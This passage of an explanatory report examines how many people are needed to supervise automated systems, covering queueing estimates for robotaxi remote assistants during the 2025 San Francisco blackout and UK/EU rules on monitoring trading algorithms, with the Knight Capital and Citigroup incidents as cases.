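A fleet that raises an average of 6 alarms an hour, each needing 10 minutes of one person's time, creates 60 minutes of work an hour. With only one supervisor, the backlog tends to grow, because idle time in quiet periods cannot be used to handle alarms that arrive in busy ones.

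For more people, let *a* be the workload (here 1, one person's full time) and *n* the number on duty. The probability that an alarm has to wait is:

P(wait) = X / (S + X)

where X = (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a), and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … up to the term aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

With two people, X is 1 and S is 2, so one alarm in three waits. With three people, X is 0.25 and S is 2.5, so 0.25 / 2.75, or about 9%, of alarms wait. The last column of the table shows how many employees each arrangement needs, at 5.15 per post.

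| People on duty | Alarms that wait | Average wait for those alarms | Alarms that wait over 5 minutes | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backlog grows | No stable figure | No stable figure | 5.2 |
| 2 | 33% | 10 minutes | 20% | 10.3 |
| 3 | 9% | 5 minutes | 3% | 15.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 0.5% | 20.6 |

With three people on duty, each is busy for only a third of the time. The idle time keeps waits short, though it will look like overstaffing to a manager who wants to save money. If harm becomes unacceptable after 5 minutes, two people on duty will respond too late to at least a fifth of the alarms, even without counting the time they need for diagnosis.

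Sharing alarms between supervisors also shortens delays. If two supervisors each handle half of the fleet, half of the alarms wait, and the average delay over all alarms is 10 minutes. If both take alarms from a single queue, the average falls to 3 minutes 20 seconds. Waymo uses a similar system, in which assistants return to a general pool after each request. But it sends requests only to assistants with the right certificate, so only some of the pool can take difficult cases.

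These results depend on alarms arriving at random and independently of each other. The formula also requires handling times to vary in a particular way, but this requirement matters less.

### When every alarm comes at once

Six alarms an hour could come from 60 systems that each raise one alarm every ten hours. If a faulty update makes all 60 raise an alarm in the same minute, three supervisors face 600 minutes of work. Ordinary alarms still take up one person's time, so the other two need five hours to clear the backlog. The 9% chance of waiting is correct only if alarms are independent, and these are not. An organisation that wanted to answer all 60 immediately would need 60 people on duty and more than 300 on the payroll.

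On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, answers came late, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited.

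Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, and just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., according to The Voice of San Francisco. The count covers stoppages of two minutes or more, as Wang reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). (The county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but seems to have counted stoppages as cars.)

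The stoppages averaged 145 an hour over those 11 hours. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide. If it had as many in December, they could have spent almost half an hour on each stoppage, though a typical request takes only seconds. The comparison is rough, because the assistants also served other cities and Waymo has not published the number of requests. Still, it suggests that the bunching of requests was a bigger problem than their total number.

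The surge also delayed people trying to report blocked streets. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. A stopped robotaxi is not safe if someone needs the road, and SFCTA's summary describes an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes.

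Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, though the system's designers were partly responsible. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its service was young and had not adapted them to the size of its fleet. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free them in a particular order. It doubted that a company could easily do this if it treated each car as independent, as Erlang's formula treats alarms.

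Reserve staff help somewhat. In the 60-system example, six more people would cut the time to clear the backlog from five hours to 75 minutes, if they were already at their desks. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it watches how busy its assistants are and can bring in more, move work to another centre or make fewer cars available. The last measure reduces the number of possible alarms and doesn't require anyone to find trained staff at short notice.

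Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led a hearing on the blackout, concluded that Waymo needed a much larger workforce for emergencies. He was probably right about the hotline, where each caller needs a person. For the cars, though, Waymo would have been paying extra staff to give the same answer hundreds of times. Its main remedy was to send one message to the whole fleet. Wang reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars at dark traffic lights no longer need to contact an assistant in a regional outage. A person still has to recognise the shared cause and approve the message, but only once for all the cars.

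Automatic limits cover the time before anyone recognises the cause. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe when an assistant doesn't reply, for instance by pulling off the motorway, so assistants can be slow or absent without causing a crash. But 800 vehicles stopping together may cause harm even if one stopping would not.

### What the published ratios count

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet figure includes cars that are parked or charging, and the 70 excludes assistants who are off duty. If each post takes 5.15 people to staff, Waymo would employ about 360 assistants, or one for every eight cars. Waymo has not published the total number it employs, and it declined to give Markey an official ratio, which it considers confidential.

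The Chinese company WeRide told investors that it had gone from one assistant per 10 vehicles in 2024 to one per 40. But in Saudi Arabia it had one for every three, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), which puts its rival Pony AI at one per 20. Because WeRide's ratio differs more than tenfold between countries, no single figure measures its technology. A new service in an unfamiliar city probably needs more help, and even a small fleet needs somebody on duty.

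None of these ratios shows whether staffing is adequate, because outsiders do not know how often the vehicles ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to tell him. If each request took 30 seconds, one assistant could serve 43 cars only if each car went at least 21 minutes between requests. Waymo's cars may go far longer than that, which would leave the assistants with time to spare, but they may fall short of it at rush hour.

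Remote assistants are only part of the workforce. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) lists field response, maintenance, cleaning and customer support among the jobs that remain. It also describes a 2024 study by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, whose models suggested that replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis could cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. That would leave 24% to 43% of the jobs, far more than one job per 43 cars would imply. These estimates depend on the staffing ratios assumed in the models.

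| Arrangement | Ratio | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force drone patrol, crews | About 10 crews per continuous patrol | Crews for all shifts | Maintenance staff and video analysts |
| US Air Force Predator patrol, total | 168 people per continuous patrol | Crews, maintenance staff and analysts | The manufacturer's designers |
| Google on-call team | At least 8 engineers at one site, or 6 at each of two | Everyone on the rota | Number of systems covered, and their developers |
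| Waymo | 1 assistant per 43 cars | Assistants on duty, against the whole fleet | Off-duty assistants, field crews, cleaners and mechanics |
| WeRide in China | 1 assistant per 40 cars | Remote assistants | Field staff, and how often cars need help |
| DARPA's OFFSET | Up to 250 robots per small unit | Robots in one mission, as a target | People who launch, repair and recharge them |

A drone patrol has a crew of two on duty for the aircraft on station, while Waymo has one assistant on duty for 43 cars, so the patrol uses 86 times as many people per machine. Comparing the patrol's full ten crews with that one assistant would give a ratio of 430, but the ten crews cover all shifts and Waymo's figure covers only the people on duty. Much of the 86-fold gap exists because a drone crew controls its aircraft and camera throughout the flight, while a robotaxi assistant answers a question and moves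 on to another car.

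## Designers, traders and independent monitors in trading firms

Staffing ratios are hard to compare partly because employers divide the work differently. Trading firms have less freedom to do this because EU and UK regulators specify who must test, approve and monitor a trading algorithm, and who must be able to question the trader in charge. Most of these rules are in RTS 6, which the UK kept after it left the EU.

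This section follows one invented algorithm from the first idea to an ordinary day's trading to show what each role involves. Its progress is based on what regulators require and what they have found in real firms.

### From an idea to a limited launch

A quantitative analyst, a researcher who looks for patterns in market data, notices that the share prices of two similar companies usually move back together after drifting apart. She tests the idea on past prices, which is called backtesting, and a developer turns it into code. The trader who will run the program agrees with them on which markets it should trade in and how much money it may put at risk.

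The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, interviewed designers, traders and independent monitors for *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018). The FCA favoured firms in which one project leader oversaw the whole process, the groups talked openly, and a separate team checked the code.

Tyler Capital, the London firm that stopped trading when a ship cut its cables, has relied entirely on machine learning since 2014. Its system devises the strategies itself instead of starting from an analyst's idea, so the designers now work more on the system and the data it learns from. Min and Borch found that the firm had procedures to keep out faulty data and to make sure the system did not manipulate the market.

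When the code is ready, other people test it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, asks in supervisory statement SS5/18 for a competent testing team that took no part in writing the code (PRA, 2018). The testers check that the algorithm exchanges messages correctly with the trading venue's system (conformance testing) and run it in a simulated market to see how it performs under stress.

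Firms vary in how thoroughly they test their algorithms. The FCA examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Some tested against past crises, some against invented scenarios, and some against both. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and in some cases did not properly understand how the vendor had developed the product.

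The PRA expects each department that would have to deal with an algorithm's failure to sign off the risks that concern it, in normal markets and in severe but plausible conditions. It also expects every algorithm to have a named owner who answers for its use and performance. In the better firms that the FCA saw in 2018, a committee with members from risk, compliance, legal, technology, finance and operations checked the documents at several points. In weaker firms, a few people signed at the end and none of them was independent. Under RTS 6, a designated senior manager must then authorise the launch. This manager has probably not read the code, so the decision depends on how good the tests are and how candidly people report the results.

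RTS 6 also requires the firm to set limits before the launch, including on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the value of its orders and the number of venues it uses. On its first morning, the invented algorithm might trade one pair of shares on one exchange, 100 shares at a time. Firms in the 2025 review sent small pilot trades like these, examined them closely and expanded slowly. The analyst and the developer are especially useful at this point because they can best tell whether a surprising order is a mistake or the strategy working as intended.

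### A day of live trading

Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), commonly called RTS 6, requires two sets of people to watch for disorderly trading in real time. They are the trader in charge of the algorithm and either the risk management department or a separate risk control function, which must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge her. The firm may hire an outside company to do this second job.

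The trader watches how an algorithm is performing, while the independent monitor watches how much it adds to the firm's total risk. The PRA expects risk managers to assess exposure during the day and keep it within the level the firm's governing body has agreed to accept. They must also plan for an algorithm that stops unexpectedly and for one that keeps running out of control.

Under Article 16, an alert must reach these people within five seconds of the triggering event. A firm losing money at Knight Capital's rate would lose about $800,000 in that time, and the alert completes only the detection step. Some firms in the 2018 review therefore warned their monitors early, with visual and audible alarms at 50% and 80% of a limit. In the earlier example of a fault that loses 2 units a minute against a limit of 10, the first alarm would sound after 2.5 minutes and the second after 4. A monitor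 who ignored the first alarm would have one minute after the second before the automatic stop.

Support engineers maintain the systems the algorithm depends on, such as its data feeds, network links and servers. When a link fails, they may know before the trader does. The compliance department, which makes sure the firm obeys the law, mostly works more slowly. Its surveillance staff usually look for market manipulation in the previous day's orders, by which time they can also see how the price moved afterwards.

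How quickly traders and independent monitors can reach an algorithm's designer depends on the firm. At a firm with about 50 staff, like Tyler Capital, the trader can probably walk over to the designer's desk. The FCA found in 2025 that many firms created and developed algorithms globally but approved them in the UK, so the designer may be off work in another time zone when something goes wrong. If the firm bought the algorithm, the designer works for another company.

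The law requires that regulators and trading venues be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. But Article 16 sets no time limit for making contact and does not require the designer to be on call. A firm can therefore comply fully and still be unable to diagnose an unfamiliar fault until the next morning.

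### Who may change a live algorithm

A trader in charge of an algorithm may be able to raise one of its risk limits herself if she thinks it is trading too cautiously in a volatile market. The FCA's 2018 review commended firms that let selected front-line staff adjust certain controls within levels agreed beforehand with the risk department. The FCA reasoned that if changing a limit is too burdensome, people will set it so high at the start that they never need to change it.

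She should not be able to change the code. RTS 6 requires firms to keep the environment in which developers test an algorithm separate from the one in which it trades, and a substantial update needs the same senior approval as a launch. The table shows who can make each change, based on RTS 6, the PRA's expectations and the practices that the FCA commended.

| Change | Who makes it | What has to happen first |
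|---|---|---|
| Adjust a risk limit within an agreed range | Selected traders or other front-line staff | The risk department agrees the range |
| Move a risk limit outside that range | A person whom the firm's list of controls names | Somebody with authority approves it |
| Use the algorithm in a new market | The trader in charge | In many firms, the same review as for a new algorithm |
| Change the code substantially | A developer | New tests and a senior manager's authorisation |
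| Make a minor change to the code | A developer | Whatever the firm's own policy requires |

The last row is the weakest point, because each firm decides for itself which changes are minor. Some firms in the 2025 review had not clearly written down what counted as a material change. Others required senior approval for every change, or checked afterwards for material changes that staff had wrongly treated as minor. The PRA also expects firms to stop developers from getting round the rule by splitting a large change into several small ones that receive lighter tests.

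These restrictions deliberately slow repairs, because a hurried correction could do more damage than the original fault. A developer who finds the error at 11 a.m. cannot correct it immediately, so the trader and the monitor need ways to restrict or stop the algorithm without changing its code.

### What Min and Borch saw at Tyler Capital

Min and Borch had unusually good access to daily work at trading firms, whereas regulators mostly see documents and prepared meetings. With colleagues, they conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between September 2017 and December 2020, mainly at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. At Tyler Capital, they interviewed 18 people, some several times, and read 324 pages of confidential documents. They also visited the firm three times, for a couple of days each, with passes that let them into every part of it.

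Staff at Tyler Capital watched the exchange's order book through live market data, along with the firm's own open orders and risk exposure. An automatic alarm alerted them if they lost monitoring, and this alarm started the response to the cut cables in 2017. The head of trading then followed a procedure the firm had written in advance, which specified whom to involve and what to assess.

The network returned about 12 hours after he had stopped trading, but the firm first checked its systems and compared all its orders with the exchange's records. It kept a backup network running for another 12 hours. Staff then met to work out the cause, the cost and whether they had reacted quickly enough.

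Min and Borch see all five habits of high-reliability organisations in this response. For instance, they say the firm deferred to expertise because the head of trading led the response instead of the machine-learning specialists. That example is not very convincing, because he was a senior manager as well as the relevant expert. The incident doesn't show whether a junior engineer could have stopped trading against his wishes.

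In the autumn of 2018, the firm hired a US law firm to put it through an imaginary disaster. In the scenario, the trading system's strategies interacted badly, built up huge positions and set off a market panic while the firm's usual monitoring was defective. Lawyers then questioned the staff as a regulator would. To make the disaster possible, the engineers had to let the system do things its controls normally prevent.

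The lawyers concluded that the firm's protections were extremely strong, but Tyler Capital was paying them, so that verdict deserves some caution. More usefully, staff found monitoring procedures that were too informal and tightened them. An exercise like this also tests whether people can explain who was responsible for what, which a simulated market cannot do.

Min and Borch recommend that trading firms widely adopt the habits of reporting small failures, investigating them properly and rehearsing their response. They also say a firm should treat a failure at a supplier or an exchange as its own problem, because its algorithms are so closely connected to others. They want automatic responses to back up the human ones.

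Min and Borch think a market can be unsafe even when the firms in it are careful. Many firms use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when losses reach a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger another firm's stop-loss order, and because these orders stay hidden until they are triggered, nobody can foresee the chain of sales. Min and Borch therefore also want market-wide measures, such as stronger obligations on some firms to keep trading in turbulent periods.

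It is unclear how well Tyler Capital represents other firms. It agreed to let Min and Borch name it, perhaps because its managers hoped to set a standard for the industry. Min and Borch checked what people told them against documents and observation, and were convinced that the firm's commitment was genuine. But they also think the firm has gone further than most, so it is good evidence of what a small firm can do but only weak evidence of average practice.

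### What the rules require of staff

Article 2 of RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with the people who have detailed technical knowledge. They must also have direct access to the kill switch or be in contact with somebody who does. The rule is based on the assumption that a basic understanding and continuous contact are enough for compliance staff to oversee experts.

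Article 3 sets a higher standard for the staff who manage algorithmic trading. They need sufficient technical knowledge of the systems and algorithms, how to monitor and test them, the trading strategies, and the firm's legal duties. The firm must also have enough of these staff. The article sets no staffing ratio or examination, so the firm has to judge what is sufficient and be able to defend that judgment to its regulator.

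British regulators require firms to name the people responsible for these duties. Under SS5/18, a firm's governing body has to identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and record this in that person's statement of responsibilities. The firm also has to list the owner of every algorithm and risk control. Below the senior manager, algorithmic trading is a "certification function", which means the firm itself must certify that the people who do the job are fit for it. The function covers people who approve the launch of an algorithm or a material change to it, and people who monitor algorithms.

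The United States regulates the designers more directly. In January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, began requiring certain designers to register as securities traders and pass the traders' examination. The rule applies to people with primary responsibility for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and to those who supervise that work day to day. It does not cover everyone who writes part of the code. The examination can teach developers to recognize market manipulation, but it does not check their programs for bugs.

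The text of the European rules has changed little. In February 2026 ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing to make national supervision of algorithmic trading more consistent, including supervision of governance, testing and outsourcing. The briefing is not binding, as the law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, so RTS 6 is unchanged. In Britain, the FCA Handbook's text of Article 16 still matched the EU original in November 2025. The FCA has since proposed moving other EU trading rules into its own handbook, including RTS 7, which governs trading venues. The proposals described in A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* do not include RTS 6.

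### Monitors who rely on the programmer

A general understanding and continuous contact may not be enough. Culley's *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* (2023) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in the spring and summer of 2021. One of them, a senior compliance professional, thought very few people outside the developers and the trading side could explain even in basic terms what each algorithm did. His firm kept a plain-language register of its algorithms, as the FCA recommends, but readers still needed some knowledge to follow it.

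Another compliance professional said that compliance checks can lose their independence through contact with experts, because most compliance staff do not come from algorithmic trading and believe what the programmer tells them. An interviewee from outside compliance said that people on the trading side would "pull the wool over the eyes of compliance people". One manager doubted that surveillance staff should be closely involved in trading. In small firms, compliance officers may have little time for algorithms because they also handle customer complaints and check advertising.

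The first of these problems can arise even when everyone is honest. A programmer who mistakenly believes that his code ignores cancelled orders will sincerely say that it does, and a compliance officer who can't read code has no way to discover the error. One interviewee, who had worked on algorithmic compliance for much of his career, admitted that he couldn't read code. He was encouraged that more people were entering the profession with experience of programming in Python.

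The interviewees also meant different things by a kill switch. For some it was a series of people who intervened early, for others it was part of the automated trading process, and one said his firm had none because it did not trade on its own account. None of them discussed who had access to it. Culley suggests that they may never have needed one, or may have preferred not to talk about it. A firm whose staff disagree about what the kill switch is will probably lose time when they need it.

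Several interviewees also doubted the value of real-time monitoring. A specialist at a surveillance software company preferred to examine trades the next day, when he could see how the price had moved afterwards. An experienced surveillance professional said that watching live trading would fundamentally change the compliance department's job, and that the trading side should do it. These views are reasonable for detecting market manipulation, which often becomes visible only as a pattern over time. They don't count against live monitoring for malfunctions, because a runaway algorithm could ruin the firm before the next morning.

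Culley's sample has limits. The participants were Culley's professional contacts and people those contacts knew, and some people invited refused. Of the eight firms described, five were brokerages that mainly carry out clients' orders, one was a retail brokerage, and only two, a hedge fund and a market maker, traded by algorithm for themselves. Most interviewees held senior posts and none was listed as a programmer, so the people whom compliance staff supposedly depend on had no chance to respond to that claim. Interviewees recalled no serious incident caused by poor sign-off, which could mean that the controls work or that the firms had been lucky.

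The FCA's reviews support the main finding with different evidence. In 2018, the FCA found that most small specialist firms involved compliance staff throughout an algorithm's development, though these staff did not always know enough to ask the right questions. In large firms, compliance was not always fully involved. In the 2025 review, the ten trading firms understood RTS 6 better than those in the earlier review, and at some of them compliance staff strongly challenged the developers. At others, compliance staff still lacked the technical knowledge to question how an algorithm traded, and some understood the risk controls poorly. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the FCA used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm's management, to make sure that two firms improved.

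Regulation can strengthen these monitors even if firms apply it imperfectly. A 2013 German law on high-frequency trading made firms tag each order with the algorithm behind it. A compliance officer who can ask which algorithm sent a particular order no longer has to rely entirely on the programmer's general description. The sociologist Nathan Coombs conducted 15 individual and group interviews about the law with compliance officers, IT staff and regulators. Some small firms openly failed to comply because they did not understand algorithms they had bought, and firms interpreted the tagging rule creatively. But the law gave compliance officers more power and brought them closer to daily operations. Coombs acknowledged that the regulators he interviewed may have been too positive about their own work.

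### Independence against expertise

The person who knows an algorithm best usually built it or makes money from it, and someone with no stake in it often knows too little to judge it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a firm gains and loses by choosing either person to monitor it.

Suppose a trader recognises 90% of faults but stops the algorithm promptly in only half of those cases, because she hopes to recover the loss. She deals with 45% of all faults in time. An independent monitor recognises only 50%, but acts promptly on 90% of those, so he also deals with 45%. If the two succeed or fail independently of each other, the share that at least one of them deals with is:

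1 − (0.55 × 0.55) = 70%

If the monitor learns of a fault only when the trader tells him, and she tells him only after she has decided to stop, he adds nothing and the figure falls back to 45%. The danger in Culley's interviews is that the firm has two monitors on paper but only one in practice, because the second just repeats what the trader tells him.

Some firms try to solve the problem through whom they hire. One of Culley's interviewees thought that the best monitors were people who had done the programming or trading themselves, including those who had not succeeded as traders, and wanted this to become a normal career path. Suppose such a monitor recognises 80% of faults but acts promptly on only 75% of those, because he sympathises with his former colleagues. He deals with 60% of faults alone, and he and the trader together deal with 78%. The less expert monitor would do better alone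 only if the expert acted promptly on less than about 56% of the faults he recognised.

However, the calculation probably overstates the former trader's value as a monitor. He learned the business from the same people as the current trader and may share her blind spots, and so miss the same faults. Two monitors from different backgrounds can be more useful together than their individual scores suggest.

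A monitor can be independent in his reporting line, in his judgment, or in both. Article 16 concerns the reporting line, so a former trader can satisfy it completely if his pay and promotion do not depend on the trading desk. Independence of judgment is harder to require by law because it depends on whether the monitor has his own sources of information and is willing to be unpopular. A firm should at least make sure that nobody monitors an algorithm he helped write.

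The expertise a monitor needs also depends on the task. Enforcing a loss limit takes very little, but working out before a launch how the algorithm might fail takes technical knowledge. It therefore makes sense to put the strongest experts into independent testing and sign-off, where there is time to argue, and to give the live monitor simple limits that do not depend on anyone's explanation. The PRA's rule that a separate team must test the code fits this approach. So does its requirement that risk and other control departments have the authority to restrict trading, because a monitor's expertise is of little use if the trader can ignore him.

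Small firms have the most trouble filling both posts. The FCA found in 2018 that they often combined the risk function with other roles, which made its independence hard to demonstrate. However, Min and Borch note that the owners of small trading firms often have their own money at stake, which gives them a strong reason to supervise closely. Owners are not independent, because they share in the profits, but they also bear the losses, whereas a trader may lose only a bonus. Article 16 allows firms to use outside monitors, who could supply the missing independence. These monitors would still need someone to teach them the firm's algorithms, at first probably the programmer.

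## How trading is stopped and who may stop it

A monitor who can restrict trading is one of several safeguards and usually acts late. Software checks orders before they leave the firm, so by the time a person notices a fault, some bad orders have already passed those checks. If the trader and the monitor also fail to stop them, the exchange may still refuse the orders or halt the market.

### Five layers

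The table lists the layers in the order in which they normally act on a faulty algorithm.

| Layer | Trigger | Who or what decides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits inside the algorithm | A preset number of trades, loss or price change | Software, using limits that people set | Orders already at the exchange, and everything bought so far |
| The firm's checks before an order leaves | An order that is too large or too far from the market price, or too many messages | Software, though staff can release a blocked order in exceptional cases | Everything sent before the blocked order |
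| The trader's pause | A loss or holding that the trader cannot explain | The trader | The algorithm's holdings, and all other algorithms |
| The firm-wide kill switch | A fault that staff cannot confine to one algorithm, or a loss of monitoring | A person named in the firm's policy, or software | The whole firm's holdings |
| The exchange's blocks and halts | An order above the exchange's size limit, or a sharp price move | The exchange | Holdings, which nobody can sell there during a halt |

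Limits inside the algorithm can stop a program that is repeating itself. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to count how many times a strategy has run. After a preset number of runs, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The firm's own checks apply to every order, whether an algorithm or a person produced it. RTS 6 requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range. It also requires caps on an order's value, its number of shares and the number of messages sent. A firm may override a block only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it, so a trader should not be able to release her own mistaken order.

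The trader's pause is the first layer that depends on a person noticing a problem, so it works only if the trader can notice, decide and act before the harm becomes unacceptable. The pause stops only one algorithm. The kill switch can also cancel the orders of algorithms that are working properly, which makes people more reluctant to use it.

Exchanges reject orders that exceed their size limits. They also halt trading after sharp price moves, under rules known as circuit breakers. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, unless this happens near the end of the day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening. But only price moves trigger it, so a faulty algorithm has already moved the market by then, and an error spread over hundreds of shares may not move any of them far enough to trigger a halt.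 A halt also stops a firm from selling what it bought by mistake.

### What a stop leaves behind

Cancelling an order does not undo the part that has already traded. Suppose an algorithm has mistakenly bought 400,000 shares at £5 each and has orders open for another 100,000. The kill switch cancels the 100,000. The firm still owns shares worth £2 million, and every 1% fall in the price costs it £20,000. Selling them all at once may push the price down, but if the firm sells slowly, it may lose money while it waits. It can also hedge by taking an opposite position in something whose price moves similarly.

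Deciding how to handle outstanding orders and positions takes a trader's judgment. RTS 6 requires written arrangements for managing them but does not specify who must do it. The trader who ran the algorithm knows the shares best, but she may want to hold them until the loss disappears. It would be sensible for her to sell them by a deadline someone else sets.

A block can also create an unwanted position. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London subsidiary describes a client who wanted to move 3.5 million shares to the firm from another bank in May 2018. Citigroup had to both buy and sell that number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. The desk that handled rejections noticed only the purchase, split it in two and bought 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. It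 saw the rejected sale too late. Citigroup's own purchase had raised the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The trader had not told the desk the orders belonged together, and the desk's software didn't show it either.

### RTS 6 Article 12 and the US market access rule

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch. The switch must work on every trading venue the firm is connected to, and on clients' orders as well as the firm's own. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the others.

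The article covers orders, not the program that sends them. In the first section's invented example, the operator cancelled an order and the algorithm replaced it within a second. Article 14 therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the trading system, without creating disorderly trading conditions. It also requires a policy on using the kill switch, staff training and an annual test. The monitoring staff must initiate remedial action when necessary, but the firm's policy determines who may use the kill switch. (Culley's interviewees did not even agree on what a kill switch was.)

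The American counterpart is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for a customer or the whole firm, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

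These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen the financial limits on its own trading. A broker may hand over some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but remains responsible for them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Unlike RTS 6, the US rule does not mention a kill switch. It relies on keeping bad orders out of the market, while the European rules also cover orders that get through. Knight Capital was already subject to the US rule when its order router failed.

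### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives few clock times for the incident, but shows how one small omission led to a disaster.

Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would then have kept sending orders if activated. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

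From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required it. The SEC believed that a simple double-check could have prevented the whole episode.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight needed a support engineer whose job was to read them and who could postpone the launch. Stopping before the market opened would probably have cost Knight the least, because the runaway trading had not begun.

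At 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg and sent orders continuously. Senior staff at Knight noticed a large volume of positions building up at the opening but had difficulty diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. The positions appeared in an account that held trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

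That account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it across the firm. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, to $6.65 billion. At that rate, Knight could have reached an enforced limit within about a second. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, so the people watching the screen had no agreed point at which to stop it. Knight lacked an independent monitor with a working limit and permission to disconnect the router.

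Between 9:30 and about 10:15, Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, because the reused setting then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The engineers had access to the system, but the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. They needed an incident leader who would order a stop before anyone attempted a repair.

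Knight stopped sending orders at about 10:15 a.m., after roughly 45 minutes. By then its router, SMARS, had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. A check that compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it could have revealed the fault at once.

After the trading stopped, Knight still had to unwind its positions. It had bought a net $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of 74 others. These amounts nearly balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market would have cost it relatively little. But its orders had probably raised the prices of what it bought and lowered the prices of what it sold, and reversing the trades was expensive. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, attribute the $460 million loss to selling back the unwanted shares. The loss was about 7% of the combined positions. The often-quoted $10 million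 a minute is therefore an average that includes the cost of unwinding the positions.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In later reviews, a senior member of the business unit concerned had to approve the reviewers' work, so the reviewers were only weakly independent. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

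### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight's software did something nobody intended, whereas the algorithm at Citigroup's London subsidiary correctly carried out a mistaken instruction. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. This account comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice of the same day.

| Time | Event | Role that was absent or lacked authority |
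|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the firm's internal orders hands over to another desk because of scheduled leave | A deputy who regularly did this work |
| 08:54 | The trader types 58 million into the box for quantity instead of the box for value | A second person to check the basket |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms the remaining $196 billion | A person whose approval the trader needed |
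| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The system raises 284 alerts about large orders | A monitor who would escalate them |
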